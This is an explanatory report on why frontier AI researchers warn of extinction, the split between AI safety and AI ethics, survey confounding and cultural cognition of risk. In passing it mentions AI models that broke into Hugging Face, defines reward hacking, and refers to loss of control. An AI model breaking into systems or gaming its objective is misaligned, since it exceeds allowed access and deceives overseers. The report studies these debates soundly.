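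Hubinger was one of two current Anthropic employees who responded in agreement with Coxon, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. Amodei wrote of agreeing with Coxon much more than disagreeing, according to paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Outside the company, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

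### Why do company researchers warn about their own products?

The toxicologists in industry tended to play down evidence that chemicals were dangerous. Many researchers at frontier AI companies do the opposite and warn about the dangers of AI. People have interpreted these warnings in four main ways, and each interpretation leads to different predictions.

| Interpretation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
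| Marketing | Warnings stress how powerful the products are and cost the company little. Staff are less worried in private than in public. |
| Statements against interest | People issue warnings even when doing so could cost them money or a job, or embarrass their employer. |
| Better access | Concern rises after people see unreleased systems, including among those who build the models. Outsiders who get the same information also become more worried. |
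| Selection | Staff were worried before they joined. Concern is greatest at companies with a reputation for safety and changes little with new evidence. |

A warning that AI could threaten humanity can also work as an advertisement, because a system that dangerous must be very capable. Sceptics have long suspected companies of using such warnings to make their products seem all-powerful, and Fortune notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios reported a related objection from Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, who said technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. Bores cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. *Pacing the Frontier* partly fits this suspicion, since it committed no company to anything.

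Other predictions of the marketing explanation have failed. Frontier company researchers described the same concerns in anonymous interviews, where they had little to gain by promoting their employer. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence is also hard to explain as marketing. By the time of the July statement, a reputation for dangerous products had become bad for business. Nolan reports that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that US officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models.

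Coxon denied that the posts were a "marketing stunt", but anyone taking part in one would say the same. Leaving the industry is better evidence of sincerity. Marketing may help explain why companies publicise some warnings while lobbying against particular rules, but it is a poor explanation of what their researchers believe.

People usually give more credit to a statement against the speaker's own interest, because the speaker has no obvious reason to invent it. Coxon gave up a job, and Hubinger criticised the state of his own field at the company that employs him, so their warnings seem sincere.

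The July statement is much weaker evidence of this kind. Employees took little risk in signing a document that their chief executive or chief scientist had also signed. The pacing it describes would also apply to competitors, so no company would lose its position by supporting it. The signatories also had little reason to expect quick action from a government that had largely resisted binding regulation. In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause, saying that China would not pause.

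Employees can also suffer for staying silent in a workplace where everyone is worried. If colleagues and managers at Anthropic respect people who speak openly about extinction, a public warning may help an employee's standing there. Sincere people can also be wrong about a danger, even if they give up a career over it.

Researchers at frontier companies see systems that outsiders don't. For example, one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The difference in access could grow, since half of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves.

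Some of the predictions hold. The July signatories included people who lead the development of AI models as well as safety researchers, and Coxon had worked on pretraining. Two Google researchers wrote in comments on *Pacing the Frontier* that the speed of progress had surprised them. One had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities and still found the recent pace "a shock". This suggests what they saw at work changed their expectations, although outsiders could see much of that progress in released models.

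Access to unreleased models is more useful for judging what AI can do than for estimating the chance of extinction. That estimate also depends on how governments respond, whether alignment is solvable and how much damage a system could do before people stopped it. Hubinger's concern rests partly on the lack of a plan for alignment, which outsiders can assess to some extent from published research. Comparing staff at the same company who do and don't work with unreleased models would better test whether access raises concern, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

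People already worried about AI had a reason to apply to Anthropic. Its founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021, and it has long presented itself as more safety-minded than the other leading AI companies. Concern at frontier companies also predates today's systems. In the May 2021 survey of safety researchers, the median OpenAI respondent put the chance of a drastic loss from misaligned AI at 26 percent.

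The July signatories also selected themselves, so their number doesn't show what share of frontier company researchers agree with the statement. Companies as large as Google and Meta could have hundreds of signatories even if most of their AI staff weren't worried.

But selection probably doesn't explain everything. Leading researchers at Google and Meta signed as well, and neither company began as a response to fears about AI. Comments from people surprised by recent progress also suggest that some changed their expectations after they were hired. The "deep believers" in the interviews expected AI to become very powerful, but they didn't necessarily fear it. Someone could join a frontier company out of excitement and become worried later. Selection would then explain their belief in rapid progress, but their fear would come from experience.

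Companies in other countries could help separate these explanations, because their researchers also build advanced models but work in a different culture. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that Chinese AI companies were "very application oriented" and mainly wanted to make money, and that people there doubted an intelligence explosion was possible. If researchers at those companies are much less worried, building advanced AI is not enough to make people fear it, and the culture and recruitment of Silicon Valley companies must account for part of the difference. So far the evidence is one professor's impression from 2025, and Chinese models were less capable then than they are now.

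## How did AI safety and AI ethics become separate camps?

In a July 2023 blog post that OODA Loop excerpted, the linguist Emily Bender objected to journalists' questions about a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics, calling the description ahistorical. She is right on one point, because the two communities never formed a single group that could split. They began with different people asking different questions, and their quarrel became widely known only in 2023.

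### Two starting points

The fear that machines might escape human control is older than either community. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of the "dominance of the machine" in a 1960 essay, as Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts. A community devoted to the problem formed in the early 2000s. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces its ideas to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned these worries into five engineering problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated goal without doing what its designers wanted. Dario Amodei, the paper's lead author, now runs Anthropic.

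AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Its researchers examined software already in use, such as face recognition that led police to arrest the wrong person. In a 2018 study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The field's two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, started the same year. AI safety still has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, according to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026).

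The two traditions explain failures differently. Suppose a hiring program rejects qualified women. A safety researcher might ask why the program learned a goal its designers never intended. An ethics researcher would more likely ask whose past decisions it learned from, and whether the rejected applicants can appeal.

| | AI safety | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Origins | Writing on superintelligence, effective altruism | Critical theory, social study of technology, applied ethics |
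| Main venues | Web forums, preprints, websites of companies and nonprofits, general machine-learning conferences | FAccT and AIES |
| Typical methods | Attacking models to find weaknesses, studying their inner workings, training them on human feedback | Audits for bias, legal analysis, research with the people a system affects |
| Distinctive vocabulary | Catastrophic, backdoor, out-of-distribution | Injustice, disparity, recourse |
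| Usual account of failure | The system has the wrong objective | The system repeats and spreads existing inequality |

### Money, forums and prizes

Effective altruism paid for much of AI safety's growth. One large source of money was Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to the movement. Another was the FTX Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried supported research, media projects and new organisations in 2022. The fund collapsed later that year when his exchange went bankrupt.

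This sudden wealth prompted Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) to study how the community forms its beliefs. Their paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, starts from the Future Fund and examines four activities: community-building through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

Shazeda Ahmed described observations of the AI safety community in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink. Members mostly came from computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics, physics and philosophy, and many had read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They posted research on forums without peer review, and others quickly built on it because they considered the problem urgent. Ahmed also told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some forum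 users had advised not mentioning a project's connection to effective altruism.

From these observations the team inferred that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and that its recruitment and research reinforce each other. This is plausible, since a student might join a campus group, read its books, take its career advice and later judge other people's research by what it taught. But the choice of starting point favours the conclusion, because a search that begins with an effective altruist fund will find people with ties to effective altruism and may miss researchers who came to fear AI by another route.

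One of the prizes suggests that the community wanted more than agreement. In 2022 the Future Fund offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that bore on its basic assumptions about AI, with a panel of superforecasters among the judges. Nick Beckstead, who announced the competition, wrote that the fund hoped to expose those assumptions to scrutiny. Still, the fund chose the questions, and after FTX's bankruptcy Beckstead thought it very unlikely that anyone would receive the money.

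Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own institutions, these researchers escaped academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. If many AI safety leaders learned from the same books and colleagues, their median estimate of 25 percent is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their estimates separately.

The same could be true of AI ethics, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that nobody has studied that community in as much depth. The paper by Ahmed and colleagues itself appeared in a special issue whose contributors reviewed one another's work. The issue's editors told Hendrix that papers about power in AI had been hard to publish because earlier reviewers disliked such direct criticism of the field. The editors may be right, though safety researchers could defend their own forums in much the same way. Ahmed had previously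 worked at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, so the paper is largely one camp's view of the other.

### How separate are the two fields?

Roytburg and Miller measured the separation by looking at who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conference series between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Most of their analysis covers only the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers. Among these authors, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people in the same field. If people chose co-authors without regard to field, the share would be around half.

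In counting 83.1 percent of collaborations as within one field, Roytburg and Miller must have assigned at least some authors with both safety and ethics keywords to one side, although they describe these as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. They classified authors by the keywords in their papers, and co-authors share the keywords of any paper they write together. An author with only ethics keywords therefore could not have written a paper with an author who had only safety keywords, so if the count had included only such authors, the figure would have been 100 percent. Authors with both kinds of keyword made up 51 percent of the network.

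The shared keywords also inflate the result. Two people who had published only with each other would always be assigned to the same field, even if their wider interests differed. Roytburg and Miller checked their figure against randomly shuffled labels, but shuffling breaks the link between co-authors' keywords, so it can't correct for this. A fairer test would classify each co-author using only papers written without the other.

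Their other measures show a smaller gap. They counted how many pairs of researchers they could connect through a chain of up to five collaborations:

- 23.6 percent of pairs within safety
- 15.0 percent of pairs within ethics
- 16.9 percent of pairs with one person from each field, compared with 21.5 percent if the labels were random.

An ethics researcher was therefore slightly easier to connect to someone in safety than to another ethics researcher. In these data AI ethics looks more like a scattered field than a closed camp. Roytburg and Miller report that the best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest routes between the fields. They take this as a sign that contact depends on a few people. But the figure was still 53 percent when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration does not come from the division between the two fields.

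Published AI safety research is also much broader than the public argument suggests. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched two academic databases in November 2023, followed references in influential papers, and narrowed 2,783 candidate papers to 383. They sorted these into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as an image classifier that fails when some of its training pictures have the wrong labels. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included the few papers that directly discussed existential risk.

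Those results depend on what counts as AI safety. The search terms were words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so the results included work by engineers who may never have visited a safety forum. The search left out the forums and most preprints, where people concerned about extinction often publish. The review shows that much safety research has little to do with extinction, but it doesn't show that the community Ahmed and colleagues studied is unconcerned about extinction.

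In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine an even broader definition, which counts any project that aims to reduce harm from AI as AI safety. A study of biased hiring software would then qualify. They find that this definition conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations tend to talk about their own work.

In a 2026 study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers, all from FAccT and AIES, with those of 1,780 safety papers. Research that involves the people a system affects was common in ethics and almost absent from safety. Researchers in both fields wanted to explain how AI systems reach their decisions. Ethics researchers mostly wanted to help people hold someone responsible after a failure, while safety researchers wanted to prevent the failure.

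Safety and ethics papers have grown more alike over time, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. This may mean that the fields are converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also suggest that researchers in both fields may now write with the same AI tools, which would make their prose more similar even if their ideas were not.

### Does talk of extinction serve an ideology?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Some of the strongest criticism came from researchers who also worked on harm from AI. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, these critics thought the letter focused too much on speculative risks and disregarded harm the industry was already doing.

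Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL is their acronym for seven connected movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermism gives great moral weight to people in the distant future. Most of the other movements look forward to technology that transforms human life, for instance by ending ageing or spreading humanity through space.

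Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive explains why Google and Microsoft invested in AGI, but not why people founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. On this account, the founders had come to believe that superintelligence would bring either utopia or extinction. Gebru and Torres trace the values behind this belief to twentieth-century eugenics, which sought to improve humanity through selective breeding. They conclude that discriminatory attitudes persist in the AGI movement, and that its members use the language of "safety" to avoid answering for the harm their systems do. They want researchers to build systems that have well-defined tasks and can be tested properly.

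The historical part of the argument has some support. DeepMind's founders had ties to these circles, and effective altruism influenced OpenAI and Anthropic. But an idea's origin is little evidence of whether it is true. Wiener worried about machines dominating people decades before effective altruism existed, and so did many computer scientists in Michie's 1972 poll. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan questions whether the label is informative. It groups people who want to build superintelligence quickly with people who want to stop it, so knowing that someone belongs to the "bundle" doesn't show what they would do about AI.

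Torres answers that even the people most afraid of AGI want it eventually, because they expect it to bring immortality and the settlement of space once it is safe. That may describe some of them, but it poorly describes the many people who signed warnings about AI without any interest in living forever. Torres also accepts that many employees of AI companies don't share these visions or don't know about them.

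Critics also say that talk of extinction serves companies. Even if marketing is a poor explanation of the 2026 warnings, a company can benefit from a sincere warning if lawmakers respond by regulating hypothetical systems instead of its current products.

### Does it distract from present harm?

The claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms is easier to test than claims about ideology. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits, and then asked how concerned they were about different risks.

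The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about bias, misinformation or job losses. Participants were much more worried about these present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry, so that people who start worrying about a new risk must worry less about existing ones.

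They don't settle the dispute about resources, because even if people can worry about two problems at once, money a foundation spends on one isn't available for the other. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society told Hendrix that nonprofits linked to effective altruism and longtermism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress, and wondered what other views this crowds out. Ahmed made a similar point about lawmakers' limited time. To test whether warnings about extinction divert resources, researchers would have to follow grants and legislation over several years and estimate what would have happened without the warnings.

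Attention to extinction could also bring in new money and allies. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a reply from the safety side, argues that people should generally assume one worry does not crowd out another. At the conferences Roytburg and Miller covered, papers using only ethics keywords outnumbered those using only safety keywords by 2,959 to 2,874, so ethics research evidently had not disappeared by 2025. These counts are weak evidence against crowding out, however, because two of the twelve conference series specialise in ethics and much safety research appears elsewhere.

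Campaigners worried about extinction now have a practical reason to talk about present harm too. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise on policy, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action. They tested messages and found that concern rose more when people heard about jobs, relationships and mental health.

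### Does attention to present harm neglect larger stakes?

Safety researchers' own complaint rests on the size of the possible loss. A 1 percent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Lowering that chance to 0.99 percent would save 800,000 lives on average, more than almost any other use of the same effort could. Longtermists would put the value far higher, because extinction would also prevent future generations from living.

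The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on the original risk and how much the project reduces it, and nobody has measured either. A critic who thinks the project has no effect will conclude that it saves nobody, even if the risk is 50 percent. An audit of face recognition, by contrast, can show how many errors a software change prevents. Ahmed therefore argues that policymakers should concentrate on problems whose solutions they can test.

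This is a good reason to demand evidence that safety projects work, but a weaker reason to ignore the risk of extinction. Governments also prepare for pandemics and wars that have not happened, and nobody could wait for a measured result before trying to prevent extinction.

The other common complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, is that ethics researchers ask for "justice" or "inclusivity" without saying what an engineer should change. This is sometimes fair, but the field has also produced specific tests for bias and methods for auditing software. Some of its recommendations are for lawmakers or managers, who can decide not to use a system at all.

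### Different probabilities or different priorities?

The two camps clearly have different priorities. It is much harder to say whether they also disagree about the probability of catastrophe, because nobody appears to have published a survey of AI ethics researchers' estimates. Grace and colleagues left FAccT and AIES out of their survey, and O'Donovan and colleagues did not ask for probabilities in theirs. Roytburg and Miller counted papers, as did Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, but paper counts don't measure what researchers expect to happen.

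Some prominent critics of AI safety think the risk of an AI catastrophe is very low. Bender wrote of fears "inspired by fantasies of all-powerful 'AIs' going rogue", and Metcalf considers the movements' vision of the future too far-fetched to plan for. But people who become prominent by criticising AI safety are likely to be more sceptical than their colleagues. A less famous researcher might put the chance of extinction at 5 percent, as the median AI researcher did in 2023, and still work on face recognition because the harm it causes is certain and can be fixed.

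A survey could distinguish these possibilities by sending FAccT and AIES authors the same question about extinction that Grace and colleagues used. It should include a separate question about priorities, such as how respondents would divide a research budget between several risks. Respondents should also be able to answer that no meaningful probability exists, so that those who reject such numbers still reply. If the ethics researchers' median were near 5 percent, they would disagree with most other AI researchers mainly about priorities, but their probability estimates would still differ from those of the safety leaders.

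### Doomers, accelerationists and Luddites

People on all sides use labels that hide these distinctions. A "doomer" expects AI to cause a catastrophe, and an "accelerationist" wants AI to develop faster. "Doomer" can cover both a company researcher who puts the risk at 10 percent and a campaigner who puts it at 95 percent and wants a worldwide ban. Torres uses it for people who, by Torres's own account, also want AGI and helped start the race to build it. An ethics researcher who thinks AI is overhyped and wants strict rules for it fits neither label. Such critics get called Luddites, although the sociologist Jenna Burrell told Hendrix that none of the contributors to the 2024 special issue wanted to stop building technology.

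Labels can antagonise people even when they agree on the facts. Emma Hoes's social media post announcing the result of the headline experiments referred to existential risk as "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomed the result, which favoured the safety side, but called that phrase "beyond obnoxious".

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a wider pattern of personal attacks, in which some critics accuse the founders of AI safety of malign intent and some people in safety dismiss ethics research as non-technical or unimportant to humanity's future. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that this hostility discourages newcomers and leaves less room for people with mixed or uncertain views. They did not measure either effect, but if they are right, the public argument makes the two camps seem to disagree more than their members do.

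## What follows when one person belongs to several groups?

The hostility between AI safety and AI ethics may be milder among people with ties to both. Social psychologists have studied for decades whether overlapping identities have this effect, though mostly with nationality, race, religion and political party. Overlapping identities also make surveys harder to interpret. If someone works for a frontier company, does safety research and belongs to a movement, any of these ties might explain an unusual risk estimate, and questionnaires often record only one or two of them.

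### Do overlapping memberships soften judgement?

In *Social Identity Complexity*, Roccas and Brewer (2002) introduced that term for how people see their own groups fitting together. People with low complexity think their groups have mostly the same members, while people with high complexity recognise that many people belong to one of their groups but not the others. *Multiple Group Membership and Well-Being* gives the example of a Barcelona resident, who has low complexity if they think all "real" Barcelonans support FC Barcelona and high complexity if they accept that some support Real Madrid or no team.

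In AI safety, low complexity might mean believing that nearly everyone in the field is also an effective altruist. A researcher who believes this may treat a safety specialist with no interest in the movement as an outsider. The belief doesn't have to be accurate, because complexity depends on how much a person thinks their groups overlap. Two people with the same memberships can therefore differ in complexity.

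Several early studies linked high social identity complexity to tolerance. *Impact of Social Identity Complexity in Unfair Events on Intergroup Bias* summarises three of them. American students who saw less overlap between their nationality, race, religion and university felt closer to outsiders. Israeli students with higher complexity were more accepting of Soviet immigrants, and Ohio residents with higher complexity were more tolerant of minorities. These are correlations, so tolerance may lead to complexity rather than the reverse. People who are comfortable with outsiders may have more varied friends and notice more easily that their groups have different members.

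In *Social identity complexity mitigates outgroup derogation in moral judgment*, Loustau, Padilla Fong and Young (2025) asked Americans how many members of each of four groups they belonged to (party, race, religion and one of their own choice) also belonged to the others. Participants then judged wrongdoing, such as a campus protest that turned into a riot and did $100,000 of damage. Across four studies, 2,215 people judged wrongdoers from the other political side, and those who saw less overlap between their own groups judged these wrongdoers less harshly.

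The relationship was weak. In the first study, complexity accounted for little more than 1 percent of the variation in judgements, and in the next two the relationship was about half as strong. Loustau and colleagues measured complexity rather than assigning it, so they can't rule out that some other trait produced both complexity and leniency. More contact with opponents is an unlikely explanation, at least in the third study, where people with higher complexity reported less contact with the other party, and less pleasant contact.

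In *40 Years of Multiple Social Categorization*, Prati, Crisp and Rubini describe a meta-analysis of experiments on how people judge someone who shares one of their groups but not another. Compared with judgements based on a single group, bias was weaker but still present towards people who shared one of two groups, and stronger towards people who shared neither. If AI researchers behave the same way, a safety researcher at a company might be fairly warm towards a colleague who works on fairness, but harsher than usual towards an ethics researcher at a university, who shares neither field nor employer.

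Thinking about several groups at once can also help. In an experiment cited in *Bridges or Barriers?*, participants prompted to do this showed less prejudice and more trust towards outsiders. But Prati and colleagues warn that people may treat a likeable outsider as an exception. An ethics researcher might come to respect one safety researcher, but decide that this person is unlike the others and keep the same opinion of the field.

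Nobody appears to have tested these findings on AI risk. Even if they applied to AI researchers, they would concern how researchers judge each other, not how likely they think catastrophe is. Someone could come to respect the other camp much more and still put the chance of extinction at 30 percent. A test would therefore need to measure both, for example by asking AI researchers the overlap questions that Loustau and colleagues used, then having them estimate the probability of catastrophe and rate arguments from each camp.

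Researchers with close ties to both camps may be rare, since Roytburg and Miller found that most co-authorship stays within one camp. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and found that those in technical areas collaborated across disciplines significantly less than those in social science or governance. They recruited mainly through a conference that brings these disciplines together, so such collaboration may be even rarer among researchers who don't attend such events.

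### Pioneers, employees and campaigners

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the early research behind modern AI. Field names both among the prominent researchers who argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation, and both signed the May 2023 statement on extinction. They are therefore advocates as well as experts. Bengio also signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, and he has a third role as lead author of the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence for policymakers.

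When Hinton left Google in 2023, he told the New York Times that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. By his own account, his job affected what he said in public. That doesn't show whether it also affected his estimate of the risk, and researchers relying on public statements would have struggled to separate the two effects.

Being a pioneer doesn't determine anyone's view either. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Hinton and Bengio, yet he puts the risk near zero.

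Evan Hubinger is both an Anthropic employee and a safety researcher. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, quotes him as saying in September 2026 that "the risk from present models is low", a remark he made alongside his warning about human extinction. An interviewer who asked only about present models could have counted him as unworried. Neither his statements nor his job shows whether he belongs to a movement.

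Other researchers who spoke out that month had changed affiliation or had worries that didn't fit their supposed group. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, agreed with Jacob Coxon's warning and said it had been "literally my day job" to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone. A survey would have counted Turner as a company researcher in May but might not have in July. Jonathan Richard Schwarz had also left DeepMind, after seven years, and turned down offers from other AI companies because of concerns about concentrated power. AI ethics researchers have long raised that concern, but Schwarz developed it while working at a frontier company.

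Journalists also have to choose between labels. Chivers presented Paul Christiano as one of the "top AI pioneers" who backed Coxon. Christiano is also an alignment researcher who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Dario Amodei and others. Readers who see only "pioneer" may think his support comes from outside the AI safety community, when he has belonged to it for years.

### How surveys hide the overlap

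One person might do alignment research at a frontier company, have published at a leading machine-learning conference and attend summits for leaders in existential risk. Their answers could count towards a different group in each study.

| Survey | What it recorded | Where she would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Field | One description of current work | Industry or AI safety, whichever she chose |
| Grace and colleagues | Academia or industry | Industry |
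| O'Donovan and colleagues | University, firm or public sector | Firms |
| Saeri and colleagues | One type of organisation, several areas of expertise | Her company, plus every area she claimed |
| Bo and colleagues | One sector, a main and a second research area | Industry, technical |
| February 2026 summit survey | Attendance at the summit | AI safety leaders |

If a safety researcher who works in industry put the risk at 40 percent, she would raise the average for industry in one study and for safety researchers in another. Readers who compared the two studies might then mistake her answers for agreement between two people.

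Broad categories hide further differences. Bo and colleagues used a technical category that includes both training models and making them safe, so an engineer who builds a system and a researcher who looks for its dangers would both choose it. The questionnaire also covered education, sector, role, country and experience, but not membership of a movement.

A survey can easily let people choose more than one answer. The questionnaire for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey on whether AI could have experiences, let researchers select several positions and several areas of expertise, so someone who worked on both AI safety and AI ethics could select both. Such answers are harder to analyze, because every extra combination leaves fewer people in each group. With 93 respondents, as in the survey by Bo and colleagues, many combinations would contain only one or two people.

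### When membership looks like an employer's influence

Comparing the views of company researchers and academics can mislead if a larger share of one group belongs to a movement concerned about AI. Suppose a survey reaches 40 company researchers, 30 of whom belong to such a movement, and 60 academics, 6 of whom do. Members put the risk of catastrophe at 30 percent on average and nonmembers at 5 percent, regardless of employer.

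| Employer | Members | Others | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 30 people at 30% | 10 people at 5% | 23.75% |
| University | 6 people at 30% | 54 people at 5% | 7.5% |

The company average is (30 × 30 + 10 × 5) ÷ 40, or 23.75 percent. The academic average is (6 × 30 + 54 × 5) ÷ 60, or 7.5 percent. Company researchers appear more than three times as worried, although the employer has no effect. Statisticians call this mixing of one characteristic's effect with another's confounding. Using medians would widen the gap here. If every member answered exactly 30 and everyone else exactly 5, the company median would be 30 percent and the academic median 5 percent.

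The gap between the two employers' averages disappears when members are compared with members and non-members with non-members. It also disappears if both employers are given the same mix of members and non-members. If members made up 36 percent of each employer's respondents, as they do in the whole sample, both averages would be 14 percent. Both calculations require a survey that asks about membership as well as employment.

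Confounding can also hide a real effect. Suppose the academics answer as before, but company researchers give much lower estimates, averaging 9.5 percent among members and 1.5 percent among others. Both groups then average 7.5 percent. A reader would conclude that employers make no difference, even though company researchers' estimates are less than a third of those from academics with the same membership status.

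This matters because some real surveys found no gap. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5 percent in both academia and industry. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found no significant difference between the estimates of the 25 people from academia and the 64 from outside it at a Harvard event. The simplest reading is that working in a university has little effect on concern, though neither result rules out opposite effects that cancel out. The Harvard groups were also too small to reveal a modest difference.

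Adjusting for membership isn't always right either. If colleagues at the company persuade people to join the movement, membership is one way the employer affects their estimates, and adjusting for it would hide part of that influence. If people join because they are already worried, membership is partly a result of their concern rather than its cause. To tell these cases apart, a survey would also need to ask when people joined the movement and when they took the job.

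### Why a belief can predict worry better than a job title

In the London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, answers varied by gender within the same profession. Bias was the greatest worry for 8 percent of women and 4 percent of men, and women were more strongly in favour of regulators considering how AI affects different groups. O'Donovan and colleagues had predicted that marginalised researchers would have different priorities because of their position in society. That may explain the differences, but women might also be more likely to work in subfields that study bias, which would be another case of confounding.

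Although women named bias at twice the rate men did, roughly 70 percent of the people who named it must have been men, because men were 81 percent of the sample. More than 90 percent of women named something else, so gender is a poor guide to what any one researcher worries about.

Researchers' worries also varied with their beliefs about AGI. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. These figures probably apply to each worry separately, since the two categories add up to more than 7 percent of all answers. Those who thought AGI inevitable were less likely to name hype, at 2 percent compared with 10 percent of the others.

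Employer type mattered less on the question of hype, where the gap between firms and other employers was three points, compared with eight for belief in AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues reported no difference between employers on existential risk.

A belief can predict worry better than a job title because it is often one of the reasons for the worry. Someone who thinks machines will never match human abilities has little cause to fear that they will take over. People with the same job title disagree on that question, which makes the average level of worry more similar across jobs. Suppose 60 percent of company researchers and 40 percent of academics thought AGI inevitable, and only this belief affected their worries. At the London rates of 5 percent for believers and 1 percent for non-believers, existential risk would be the main worry of 3.4 percent of company researchers and 2.6 percent of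 academics, a gap of less than one percentage point, compared with four between believers and non-believers.

But O'Donovan and colleagues point out that a good predictor isn't necessarily a cause. Reading about AI safety could persuade someone both that AGI is coming and that it is dangerous. People who think AGI inevitable were also more likely to name privacy as their main worry (5 percent compared with 2), which doesn't obviously follow from that belief. The two groups probably differ in other ways too. The published comparisons take one characteristic at a time, so they can't show whether women who think AGI inevitable are more worried about bias or about extinction.

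## How do party, ideology and values shape public views?

Most people have no job connected with AI, so their employer or profession can't explain what they think of it, but their political and cultural values might. Americans disagree along these lines about climate change and nuclear power, and psychologists have debated why for more than a decade.

### Cultural cognition

Much of the research on cultural cognition comes from Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale. Kahan and his colleagues place people on two scales. The first, from hierarchical to egalitarian, measures how far someone accepts differences in rank and authority. The second, from individualist to communitarian, measures how far someone thinks people should look after themselves. Hierarchical individualists tend to play down the dangers of industry, since acknowledging them would justify restricting business. Egalitarian communitarians,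 who are more suspicious of business, tend to stress the same dangers.

According to the theory, this happens because most people have a reason to share their group's view of a risk, whether or not it is correct. One person's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but someone with an unpopular opinion can lose the trust of friends and colleagues.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) surveyed 1,540 American adults for *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*. The two cultural groups disagreed most about climate change among people who knew the most science and were best with numbers, and the gap on nuclear power was also wider among these people. If the simpler explanation were right, and people disagreed about risks because many of them know too little science, the groups should have been closest at that level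 of knowledge.

Values also affect whom people accept as an expert. In *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus* (2011), Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman presented participants with fictional scientists who had impressive credentials and took a position on climate change, nuclear waste or carrying concealed handguns. Participants were much more likely to call a scientist a trustworthy expert when the scientist's conclusion fit their own values.

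Later research has weakened part of the theory. In another of Kahan's experiments, people who were good with numbers divided most sharply along party lines when interpreting data on gun control, apparently because they used their skill to defend their side. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand had also pointed out that such experiments rarely separate the effects of loyalty from those of earlier beliefs. Someone who has read for years that a risk is small has grounds to doubt a study that finds it large, even if their friends wouldn't mind them changing their view.

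The survey result on climate change holds despite these objections, but its cause is less certain. If AI followed the same pattern, the most knowledgeable liberals and conservatives would disagree the most, and teaching people more about AI could widen the gap.

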